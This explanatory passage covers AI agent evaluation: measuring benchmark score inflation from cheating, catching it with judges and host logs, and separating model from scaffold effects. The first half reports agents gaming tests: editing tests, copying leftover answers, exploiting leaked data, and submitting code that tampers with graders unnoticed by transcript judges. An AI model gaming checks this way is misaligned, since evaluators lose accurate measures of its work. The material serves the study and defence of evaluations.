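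Closing a route is harder than blocking the one command that an agent used. Luo and colleagues replay the recorded exploit to confirm that it now fails, check that an honest solution still passes, and then let agents try the repaired task afresh. The fresh runs matter because, in their case studies, the same protected information could still be reachable another way after a patch had stopped the recorded exploit. They did this for only three cases, in which none of the agents tested against the final patches reached the information and the judges accepted every new pass.

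### How many points the shortcut was worth

Shao and colleagues define the inflation, which they call the Mislead gap, as

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score obtained through the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same tasks without it.

Suppose the invented agent used a leftover answer file in 12 of its 80 passes. When the developer deletes the file and repeats the test, the agent solves 4 of those 12 tasks properly and fails the other 8. If its other results stay the same, it scores 72, so G = 80 − 72 = 8 points. Subtracting all 12 passes would give 68, which understates what the agent can do.

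In practice, the other results would vary too. Suppose the developer reran only the 80 passes, and each of the 68 honest ones had a 95% chance of passing again. Three or four of them would fail by chance, and no new passes could offset those losses because the 20 failures were not rerun. The inflation would look like 11 points rather than 8. The developer can avoid this error by running all 100 tasks several times, both with the file and without it.

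Real agents also cheat on tasks that they might be able to do without cheating. On the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, Luo and colleagues confirmed violations by Anthropic's Fable 5 on 36 of 49 tasks that it had passed. Fable 5.1, a later version, passed 24 of those 36, at least 20 of them without a confirmed violation. The comparison is only suggestive because the second set of runs used a different model, but it is another reason not to subtract every suspect pass from an agent's score.

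Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison score in five cases.

| Case | What raised the score | G |
|---|---|---|
| Book summary in WildClawBench | Full marks for an empty submission | 1.00 |
| Task in EdgeBench | A loophole in the scoring process | 0.859 |
| Another task in EdgeBench | Feedback from over 400 submissions, which revealed the hidden answers | 0.835 |
| Finding causes in data | The order of the variables | 0.621 |
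| Research questions in Frontier Science | Copying from the source paper | 0.447 |

The average of these gaps would not measure how inflated agent benchmarks are. The cases are in the table because each had a comparison score. The EdgeBench developers reported two of them as faults they found while building the benchmark, and Shao and colleagues constructed the one about causes. Each gap also covers only tasks or runs where the shortcut worked. For the invented agent, G is 8/12, or 0.67, on the tasks where it used the file, but 0.08 on the whole test.

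The effect on a benchmark depends on how often agents use the shortcut, which varied widely. Shao and colleagues audited 2,385 runs and found problems supported by evidence in 67% of the passing runs on Frontier Science but in none of the 139 runs from a machine-learning benchmark. For five of the benchmarks, they had selected suspicious runs beforehand, so not all of these shares are estimates of prevalence.

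The Frontier Science gap is less reliable than the others. Runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the remaining runs averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly the reported 0.447. The gap therefore appears to compare different runs rather than the same runs with the paper removed, and the runs that found the paper may have been better in other ways.

### Tests that make cheating visible

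Evaluators can avoid some of this investigation by building tests in which an honest agent and a cheating one get different scores. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes existing coding tasks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong result, such as 7 not being a prime number. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two incompatible results. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are flawed. An honest agent should therefore score 0, and any pass is a violation. For the tasks from SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software, the researchers confirmed that neither the original correct patch nor an empty patch could pass.

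GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the shorter one-off problems from LiveCodeBench. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) passed 50%, and OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) passed 49%. Most agents could see and edit the tests, as programmers usually can. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.

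These pass rates depend heavily on the instructions. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems when Zhong and colleagues gave it looser instructions, and 1% under the strict ones. Letting agents stop and flag a task for human attention reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but reduced Opus 4.1's much less. A 54% pass rate on impossible tasks also does not show how many ordinary passes are shortcuts, because an agent can pass an ordinary task without one.

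Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, leave the honest route open in two of their three tasks. Agents receive synthetic data and try to improve a prediction score on a public test set. Each task contains a planted shortcut that raises this score but fails on a hidden test set. In one task, the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise

where x is a list of measured features and b_e is an offset belonging to an entity e, such as a particular user. An honest model can learn βᵀx. The features carry no information about b_e, but the same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can estimate the offset by averaging each entity's past values. The hidden set contains only new entities, for which this is useless. Another task plants near-copies of the test records in the training data. In the third, the labels are coin flips, so the honest result is 50%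 accuracy and a report that there is nothing to learn.

Judges classified 57.1% of runs as cheating. The agents used models from late 2025 and the first half of 2026, and half of the runs included a rule warning against leaked or duplicated data and overlapping entities.

| Model | All runs | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.1% | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 73.9% | 65.0% |
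| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.3% | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.3% | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 20.5% | 21.1% |

The warning reduced the average by only 6.2 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. Kimi's rate is low partly because it logged no experiments in 99 of 178 runs. In the runs where it did log experiments, the rate was 46.8%.

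Neither test shows how the newest models behave. On ordinary SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Luo and colleagues found confirmed violations in 24% of passed tasks for Opus 4.7, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6-Sol, then fell to 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The runs did not all have the same access to the internet and to version histories, so the models may not have had the same opportunities to cheat. The rates also count only passed tasks, so a task drops out of the count if a model stops cheating on it and fails. This explains only about 7 percentage points of the drop between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

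### What a transcript leaves open

Every pass on an impossible task is a violation, so these runs are also a good test of judges. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, used as judges, caught 86% to 89% of the violations on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the longer SWE-bench tasks. In one run, the agent justified code that contradicted the specification as "backward compatibility", and the judge accepted this.

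Zheng and colleagues got a much worse result. They sampled 40 cheating and honest runs from 26 tasks and gave a judge only the task description, the transcript and the outcome. Its accuracy was 36.4%, which is below chance. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. Missing information alone should only lower accuracy towards 50%, so in these runs harmless actions must often have looked suspicious and harmful ones ordinary, at least to this judge.

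The missing evidence is outside the conversation between the model and its tools. Suppose the support agent's transcript shows that it opened the answer file.

- The grader's source code shows which actions could affect the score. If the grader compares only refund amounts, a copied amount will pass.
- The outcome record shows whether the attempt paid off, by giving the result for that ticket and where it came from.
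- The task's configuration shows whether the opportunity was real, for instance whether the file held this test's answers or those of an older one.
- Logs from the host, the machine that runs the test, show what happened beyond the agent's view, such as which files the grader received.

Some cheating happens only during grading. Zheng and colleagues describe a robotics task in which the agent's recorded actions were ordinary edits to its own files, but the program it submitted interfered with the test only when the grader ran it. Any record that the agent can alter is weak evidence.

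Zheng and colleagues tested BenchShield with evidence from the host on 144 runs. It gave no verdict on 18 and was right on 121 of the other 126, or 96%. Counting the undecided runs as errors lowers its accuracy to 84%. The researchers attribute the improvement over the 36.4% to the additional evidence, but BenchShield also applies fixed rules and divides the reading among several specialised judges, and many of its test runs were reference solutions or replays of known exploits.

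Kezendirane (2026) found in *Hacking or Just Failing?* that a judge can tell hacking from failing fairly well using a log of the agent's actions. The agent in this experiment matches orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of listed orders that it has marked complete. It can inflate the score by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing them from the list, but honest mistakes can have the same effect. In an example with six orders, an agent that gets three wrong and an agent that removes three from the list both get a perfect visible score, although each has done only half the work correctly.

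Kezendirane labeled the runs by replaying each one, undoing any manipulation in its final state, and recalculating the score. Restoring the removed orders lowers the score from 1.0 to 0.5. The honest failure has no manipulation to undo, so its score stays at 1.0. This procedure separates cheating from error without guessing the agent's intentions, though it can't distinguish a deliberate shortcut from a confused one.

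The main test used 60 runs by a small Llama agent, including 14 attempts to manipulate the score and 35 honest failures. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the stronger judge, caught 9 of the 14 attempts and wrongly flagged 1 of the 35 honest failures. An 8-billion-parameter Llama judge, given the same inputs, caught 4 attempts and flagged no honest failures. The AUC was 0.80 for Gemini and 0.64 for Llama. AUC here is roughly the chance that a judge rates a random manipulation attempt as more suspicious than a random honest failure with an inflated score. Because there were only 14 attempts, the 95% interval for Gemini's AUC is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

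This result is much better than the one in *BenchShield*, even though Zheng and colleagues used a far more capable judge (Claude Opus 5, compared with Flash-Lite here). This is probably because Kezendirane's log contained enough information to judge the run, unlike the logs in *BenchShield*. Kezendirane's agent could act only through ten named tools, the host recorded every action and result, and the judge's instructions described the two known ways to manipulate the score. The judge therefore had much of the information it would have found in the grader's source code. The agents in *BenchShield* worked in open computing environments, where the significance of an action could depend on files and code that the judge never saw.

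Kezendirane's results on an unfamiliar shortcut support this explanation. In 25 scripted runs, the agent added extra orders to the list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed without doing any more of the required work. Kezendirane had not mentioned this shortcut in the judges' instructions. Gemini usually described the shortcut correctly but flagged none of the runs, even when the instructions defined manipulation as anything that raises the score without real progress. The Llama judge, shown the full log, flagged all 25, but every explanation described removals that had not happened. A simple program with two rules caught all 14 attempts that used known shortcuts and none that used the unfamiliar one. It therefore makes sense to write rules for known shortcuts and to test a judge on shortcuts that its instructions don't name.

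### When an unforeseen solution is still a success

An agent that reaches the right result by an unexpected route has often succeeded in a way the evaluator didn't anticipate. Opus 4.5, for example, failed its flight-booking task because it found a better answer than the expected one. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) gives judges an instruction for such cases: "Judge what the agent obtained, not where it connected." By that standard, an agent can look up documentation online before writing correct code, but it can't download the reference solution unless the task was to reproduce a public work, in which case reading that work may be what the task requires.

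Whether the objection holds can also depend on what one wants to conclude from the score. One task audited by Shao and colleagues asks for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts 16 inputs in order, with as few comparisons as possible. The agent submitted a published network with 60 comparisons, the fewest known, and received full marks. That network would serve anyone who needs one, but the score isn't evidence that the agent can search for a network, which is what the task was supposed to measure.

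The entity task in *BAITBENCH* is a harder case because averaging a user's past values is a standard and sensible way to predict that user's next one. Without the warning, the instructions asked only for the lowest error on the public test, so some runs that the judges marked as cheating may have been good work towards a different goal. Agents given the warning knew that overlapping entities were off limits, so their 54.0% cheating rate is better evidence of misconduct than the overall 57.1%.

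The objection fails when the agent breaks an explicit instruction or leaves damage that the grader doesn't measure. For example, an agent repairing an overloaded service could make it look healthy by deleting the queue of waiting jobs. Fu and colleagues' grader therefore checks that the service is healthy, that protected data is intact, that the agent stayed within its permitted scope, and that the repair survives a restart or a repeat of the fault.

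People can disagree about these cases even when they have the same record. Two researchers on Luo and colleagues' team independently labelled 39 passing runs and agreed on 34 about whether the agent had earned the pass. The same person was harsher in all five disagreements, which suggests that they differed over the standard rather than the facts. An evaluator should write down the standard before looking at the runs. For the support agent, it might allow any source of information that will also exist when real customers write in. Taking the price from a receipt in the customer's message would then count as a success, but copying it from the leftover answer file would not, even if the refund is correct.

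## Separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's

Even when every pass is genuine, the score depends on both the model and the scaffold. If the invented support agent passes 80 of 100 tickets, improving only the model or only the scaffold might raise that to 90. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) divides the scaffold into six parts, which handle what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and verification. Published scores for different models often come from scaffolds that differ in several of these parts, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gap is due to the models.

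### Crossing models with scaffolds

A crossed design runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, with the same limits on time and steps, and repeats each combination. The smallest version has two models and two scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends also holding the task order, environment, grading script, model settings and stopping rules constant.

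Suppose the developer of the hypothetical support agent tests each of two models in two scaffolds, a plain one and one that makes the model write a plan first. The table gives the average number of passes out of 100 over many runs.

| | Plain scaffold | Planning scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 70 | 70 | 70 |

A scaffold's main effect is its average over all the models minus the overall average. A model's main effect is its average over all the scaffolds minus the overall average. The interaction is what remains in each combination:

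interaction = score − model's average − scaffold's average + overall average

For model A in the plain scaffold, the interaction term is 80 − 70 − 70 + 70 = 10. Every main effect in the table is zero, yet the choice of scaffold changes each model's score by 20 points. A developer who tested only the plain scaffold would conclude that model A is much better, and one who tested only the planning scaffold would conclude the opposite.

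A share of variance is the fraction of all the variation in the results that an effect accounts for. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and 70% of runs pass, the variance of single results is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The interaction moves each combination 0.10 away from the overall average, so it contributes 0.10² = 0.01, or about 5% of the total, even though it produces a 20-point gap. The rest comes from differences between tickets and from chance.

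Evaluators need repeated runs to distinguish a scaffold's effect on particular tasks from chance. If model A fails a ticket once in the planning scaffold, the scaffold may handle such tickets badly, or the agent may have been unlucky.

### Gaps of 28 points and more

Some of the largest gaps between a model's scores in different scaffolds come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard of Kapoor and colleagues. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected its results for SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of 50 software repair tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent, a scaffold built for such tasks, and 34% in the leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% between the same two scaffolds, and o4-mini lost nearly 48 points.

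*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a preregistered, controlled comparison of three scaffolds. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions, which require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning, three times in each scaffold. The baseline scaffold alternates between reasoning and acting. The second has a planner, an actor that carries out subtasks, and a rater that reviews progress. In the third, the model writes a complete plan and then executes it. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% with the second scaffold but 56% with the baseline.

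That 28-point gap excludes runs that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected the two planning scaffolds. If these runs count as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. Counting them penalizes the scaffolds for a faulty connection, but excluding them could favor the scaffolds if the fault tended to occur on harder questions. Both figures also mix the effect of planning with that of the tools, because the baseline had an interactive browser instead of web search and no text editor. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results allow a cleaner comparison between two scaffolds with identical tools. On the harder questions, the model scored 86.0% when it planned first and then executed, and 75.2% with the planner, actor and rater.

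Starace also tested for an interaction, meaning that a scaffold's effect depends on the language model. A statistical model that allowed for this fitted far better than one in which scaffolds help every language model equally (p < 0.0001). For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were only 4 points apart on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested every pairing of three models and three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each pairing twice.

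| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The improved scaffold compresses the context and retries failed tool calls, and the full one adds self-checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while switching models within a scaffold shifted the score by only 2.5 to 5. Each model came first in one of the scaffolds. With 100 tasks and two runs, such small differences between models could easily arise by chance, so the changes in rank are weaker evidence than the gains from the full scaffold.

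### A scaffold share of 0.3%

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found much smaller effects on the 642 software tasks that remained after they repaired or removed faulty ones from an earlier benchmark. They gave three open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, 50 minutes for each task. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single tool for running shell commands and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

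| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in whether a run passed. The model explained 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between them 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained. Dan and colleagues counted only one attempt per task for each combination of model and scaffold, so the unexplained part includes both chance and any tendency of a scaffold to suit particular tasks.

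Inkling scored 7.5 points higher in OpenCode than in Pi, while GLM-5.3's score varied by about one point across all three scaffolds.

### How large gaps and small shares fit together

A scaffold can change a model's pass rate by many points and still explain little of the variance in single results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 68% of the time in one scaffold and 34% in the other. With equal numbers of runs in each, the scaffold explains only about 12% of the variance in single results. Adding models for which the scaffold matters less, or benchmarks with very different pass rates, can reduce that share much further.

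The leaderboard's own data contain both a 48-point gap between two scaffolds and a small overall scaffold effect. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 of its runs, covering 54 models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Measured in log-odds, a scale suited to pass-or-fail results, the scaffold's main effect accounted for about 2% of the variance and the model's for about 3%. Differences between tasks accounted for 33%, and differences between benchmarks for another 26%.

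The share also depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers choose. The next table divides only the variance among the nine average scores in each of the two grids above, leaving out variation between tasks and between single runs.

| Source of variance among the nine averages | Grid of Zhang, Xu and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 88% | 9% |
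| Interaction | 9% | 11% |

The two grids had nearly opposite results. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models close together on a coding leaderboard and designed scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate. Dan and colleagues used three existing scaffolds, all of which let the model run shell commands, and one of their models was clearly weaker than the other two. Their tasks were also easy for the stronger models. GLM-5.3 passed 95.6% in its worst scaffold, so a better scaffold could have added at most 4.4 points.

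A single model can change how large the scaffold's contribution appears relative to the model's. Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculate the variance between scaffolds for each model and the variance between models in each scaffold, then divide the average of the first by the average of the second. The ratio is 7.8 in their grid and about 0.2 in SWE-Bench Pro V2. Removing one model, Inkling, raises the SWE-Bench Pro V2 ratio to about 0.8, although the remaining differences are so small that much of them may be chance.

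The gap between the best and worst scaffold is biased upward, because it is never negative and tends to grow as researchers try more scaffolds. Suppose the invented agent has an 80% chance of passing each ticket in any of three equally good scaffolds. Its scores would vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best score would beat the worst by about 7 points on average. Chance may explain some of the smaller gaps on GAIA, but it is a poor explanation for gaps of 28 or 34 points.

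Some large score gaps between scaffolds probably arise because one scaffold lacks something the task needs. Most benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard pair a general scaffold with one made for that benchmark. If the general scaffold has no convenient way to edit code, its low score on software repairs reflects the missing tool and is weak evidence of how scaffolds with that tool would perform.

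A scaffold can also do so much of the task that the choice of model barely affects the score. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. Its agent downloads trade records page by page, retries after errors and removes duplicates. The original scaffold handled all of this. Two leading models each scored 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test on one of the tasks, seven models submitted identical data in this scaffold, and all got a perfect score against the true records. When a second scaffold left the decisions to the model on the same task, four of the seven still had perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4 and the other two scored 0. The model accounted for none of the variance in scores in the first scaffold and a large share in the second.

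### Changes that an average hides

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, GLM-5.3 solved 12 tasks in Pi that it failed in OpenCode, and the reverse happened on 11. The result changed on 23 tasks, but the totals differed by one. Some of these changes would probably have occurred if GLM-5.3 had run twice in the same scaffold, but one attempt per task isn't enough to tell how many.

The pooled leaderboard data give better evidence that scaffolds affect which tasks an agent solves. Hardy and colleagues attribute about 5% of the variance to scaffolds suiting particular tasks, more than twice the share they attribute to the scaffold's main effect. With a planning scaffold, the invented agent might solve ten more tickets that involve several orders but run out of steps on ten simple ones it used to solve. Its score would still be 80, but a shop whose customers mostly ask about several orders should prefer the planning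 scaffold.

Changing the scaffold can greatly change how many tokens a model uses while barely changing its accuracy. Kimi K3 scored 96.0% in Pi using 1.3 million tokens per solved task, and 97.5% in mini-swe-agent using 2.6 million. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds, so a scaffold that reduces one model's token use may not reduce another's. The number of tool calls can also vary. On the harder GAIA questions, Starace found that agents averaged 22 tool calls in the baseline scaffold and 6.4 when they planned first and then executed.

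### Whether a ranking of models survives a new scaffold

Somebody choosing a model may care less about points than about whether the best model in one scaffold is still the best in another. Hardy and colleagues measure this with inter-scaffold reliability, which treats two scaffolds like two examiners marking the same candidates. For a benchmark with n tasks, it is

ρ = (V_model + V_model×task / n) / (V_model + V_model×task / n + V_model×scaffold + V_rest / n)

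V_model is the variance due to consistent differences between models. V_model×task is the variance that arises because some models suit particular tasks, and V_model×scaffold is the equivalent for scaffolds. V_rest is the remaining variance in single results. The formula omits the scaffold's main effect, which raises or lowers every model's score equally and so doesn't change their order. With many tasks, ρ approaches V_model / (V_model + V_model×scaffold). In the invented table, the two models have the same average, so V_model is zero and ρ approaches zero.

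The estimates for the nine benchmarks ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether they can reproduce published results. The 95% intervals are wide (0.004 to 0.577 and 0.631 to 0.947, respectively) because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. The data therefore support the claim that rankings carry over better on some benchmarks than on others, but don't give a precise figure for any one benchmark. A low value also doesn't prove that scaffolds reorder models strongly, because if the models are nearly equal in ability, V_model is small and even a slight interaction can change their order.

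Adding more tasks would do little to make the ranking of models more reliable. The reliability of that ranking, averaged over scaffolds, was 0.148 on Online-Mind2Web, and Hardy and colleagues project that an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153. The gain would not exceed 0.10 on any benchmark. A team that wants to compare models should therefore consider spending part of its budget on another scaffold before it writes more tasks.

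The same benchmarks rank complete agents, meaning fixed pairs of model and scaffold, very reliably (0.935 to 0.994), but their reliability for models alone ranges from 0.148 to 0.841. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide for a buyer who will use an agent exactly as tested but a poor one for a developer who plans to put the winning model in a different scaffold.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

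Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that nobody should use agent scores to compare models unless the scaffold is public. A valid comparison would either run every model in the same scaffold or deliberately vary the scaffold and report the results for each one. They also argue that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects scores at least as much as the choice among leading models of comparable ability.

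The stronger claim depends heavily on the word "comparable". Selecting models with similar scores makes the variance between them small before the experiment begins. Zhang, Xu and colleagues say a crossed experiment could refute them by finding more variance between models than between scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found that, but a defender could reply that Inkling was not comparable to the other two models. Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of comparability is informal and relies on leaderboards that scaffolds have already influenced.

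Disclosing the scaffold is justified even without the stronger claim, because Inkling's score changed by 7.5 points between two reasonable scaffolds. That difference is large enough to mislead someone comparing Inkling with a rival tested on a different scaffold.

The evidence so far suggests that a scaffold matters less when the tasks are easy for the model, but it doesn't always matter less to a stronger model. Starace predicted that scaffolds would matter less as models improved. This held on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, Opus had a larger gap than the smaller Claude models once the faulty runs were excluded. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the weakest model was the most sensitive to the scaffold.

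A second objection is that everybody could use one standard scaffold. A standard scaffold would give a clear ranking, but only for that scaffold, and it may favour models that suit it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues saw signs of this when they ran three models in the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one scaffold and came last in another. But they ran each combination only once on 15 tasks, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

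People never use a model without a scaffold, so for somebody buying a finished agent, separating the two is artificial and the combined score is the one to use. The separation matters when a claim goes beyond the tested agent.

### What to report with a claim

| Claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model A is better than model B | Both models' scores in each of at least two scaffolds, and whether their order changes |
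| The new scaffold raised the score | Scores for the same model in the old and new scaffolds under equal budgets, with a list of every part that changed |
| The scaffold matters more than the model, or less | How the researchers chose the models and scaffolds, the full grid of scores, and whether the shares refer to single runs or averages |
| This agent is the best one to use | Scores and costs of complete agents on tasks like the intended ones |

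All four claims need the number of tasks and runs, an interval for each score, and a description of the scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" for this description. It covers the execution environment and its limits, the tools, context handling, the control loop and retries, the logs, the checks on the model's work, and the permissions. The card would show that two agents differed in their search tool as well as their model, but not how much the search tool contributed.

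They also recommend reporting the interaction as partial eta squared, SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error), where SS is the sum of squared deviations due to each source. This figure tends to be too high in small grids, and a large value doesn't necessarily mean that the models' ranking changes between scaffolds, so they advise also reporting the number of ranking reversals.

The developer should report the scores first. In the invented grid, model A passes 20 more tickets than model B in the plain scaffold and 20 fewer in the planning scaffold. Reporting only the main effects would suggest that neither the choice of model nor the choice of scaffold matters, even though the wrong pairing would leave the shop with 20 fewer passed tickets in every 100.

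## Measuring what each part of the scaffold contributes

A developer can list every difference between two scaffolds without knowing which differences raised the score. Testing the parts one at a time may not reveal this either, because a part's effect usually depends on which other parts are present.

### Removing one part, or adding one alone

The invented support agent passes 72 of 100 refund tasks with the leftover answer file deleted. Suppose its scaffold has two optional parts: a search tool that finds the relevant passage of the refund policy, and a checker that compares each planned refund with that passage and sends the agent back to try again if the two disagree. The developer runs the repaired tasks many times with both parts, with each part alone, and with neither.

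| Parts present | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| Search only | 44% |
| Checker only | 20% |
| Both | 72% |

The usual method is ablation, which means removing one part and measuring the change in the score. Removing search lowers the score from 72 to 20, a loss of 52 points, and removing the checker lowers it from 72 to 44, a loss of 28. These losses sum to 80 points, although the two parts together add only 52. The checker can't check a refund until the search tool has found the policy, so 28 of the points require both parts, and ablation counts them twice. Adding each part alone to the bare agent gives 24 points for search and 0 for the checker, which leaves out those 28 points.

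Ablation suits a developer who wants to simplify a finished agent, since it measures how many points the agent would lose without a given part, which is 28 for the shop's checker. It fails badly when parts duplicate each other. If the agent had two equally good search tools, removing either one wouldn't lower the score, and a developer who trusted both results might delete both tools. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a team of agents that did office tasks. Two agents had the same role, the second added nothing once the first was there, and most of the team had an importance near zero when agents were removed one at a time.

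Even a simple ablation can show that part of a scaffold hurts the agent's results. In *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for materials discovery, one agent uses GPT-5.1 to choose which materials to test. Its results improved when the researchers removed the tool that ranks candidates with a fast approximate model.

### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, the average that SHAP uses for input features, avoids both the double counting and the omission because it covers every order in which a developer could add the parts. For a scaffold with a set N of n parts, let v(S) be the agent's score when only the parts in S are present. The value of part i is

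φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, including the empty set. The second bracket is the change in the score when i joins the parts in S. The first bracket is the weight of that change. There are n! possible orders, and in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of them exactly the parts in S come before i, because the parts before it can stand in |S|! orders and the parts after it in (n − |S| − 1)!.

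Two parts can be added in only two orders, so each weight is ½. Search adds 24 points if it comes first and 52 if it comes after the checker, which averages to 38. The checker adds 0 if it comes first and 28 if it comes after search, which averages to 14. The two values sum to 52, the whole gain. The values always sum to the whole gain, because the points added in any order make up the difference between the bare agent's score and the full agent's.

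*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the conditions that make the Shapley value the only way to divide a score among the parts. Parts that add the same amount to every set of other parts get equal values, a part that never changes the score gets zero, and if the score is the sum of two other scores, a part's value is the sum of its values for each. The formula can also divide credit among the steps of a run.

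### Five components in 32 combinations

In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested every combination of five scaffold components: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. The tasks were 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several encyclopedia articles, and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. HotpotQA answers are scored from 0 to 1 by how many words they share with the correct answer.

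On HotpotQA, an agent using Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components, averaged over ten repetitions (p = 0.023). Liu calls this cross-component interference, meaning that adding a component lowers the score. The Shapley values show which components were responsible on average.

| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
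| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

These values come from one repetition, in which the full agent scored 0.210 on HotpotQA and the bare model 0.047. Tool use dominates partly because, as Liu acknowledges, the prompt describing the tools also contained the command for submitting an answer, so agents without that prompt had no proper way to submit one.

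Interference was weaker in more capable models. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, adding reflection to tool use raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, but the full agent scored 0.372. Liu reports that all eight combinations tried with Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 0.395 and 0.398. Only the small Llama's HotpotQA results come from repeated runs.

The components were also much simpler than their names suggest. "Memory" was an instruction of about 300 characters to keep track of what the model had found. The agents had at most four steps, so they had little to plan or remember. The negative value for planning is therefore evidence about telling a small model to plan a short task, and has little bearing on a scaffold with a separate planner and hours of work to organise.

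### A good additive fit and effects that change sign

Liu infers that developers can assess components independently, because an additive model explains 91.6% of the variance among the 32 HotpotQA scores. In that model, each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever else is present. But Liu also reports that some components raise the score in some combinations and lower it in others. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.07, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.09. If such reversals are common, assessing components independently is a mistake.

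The additive fit mostly reflects the effect of tool use. The 16 combinations with tool use average 0.204 and the 16 without it average 0.043, and that difference accounts for about 86% of the variance in Liu's scores. But nobody would deploy the combinations without tool use. Among the 16 that include it, additive effects of the other four components explain only about 37% of the variance, so the fit doesn't help much with choosing which of them to add.

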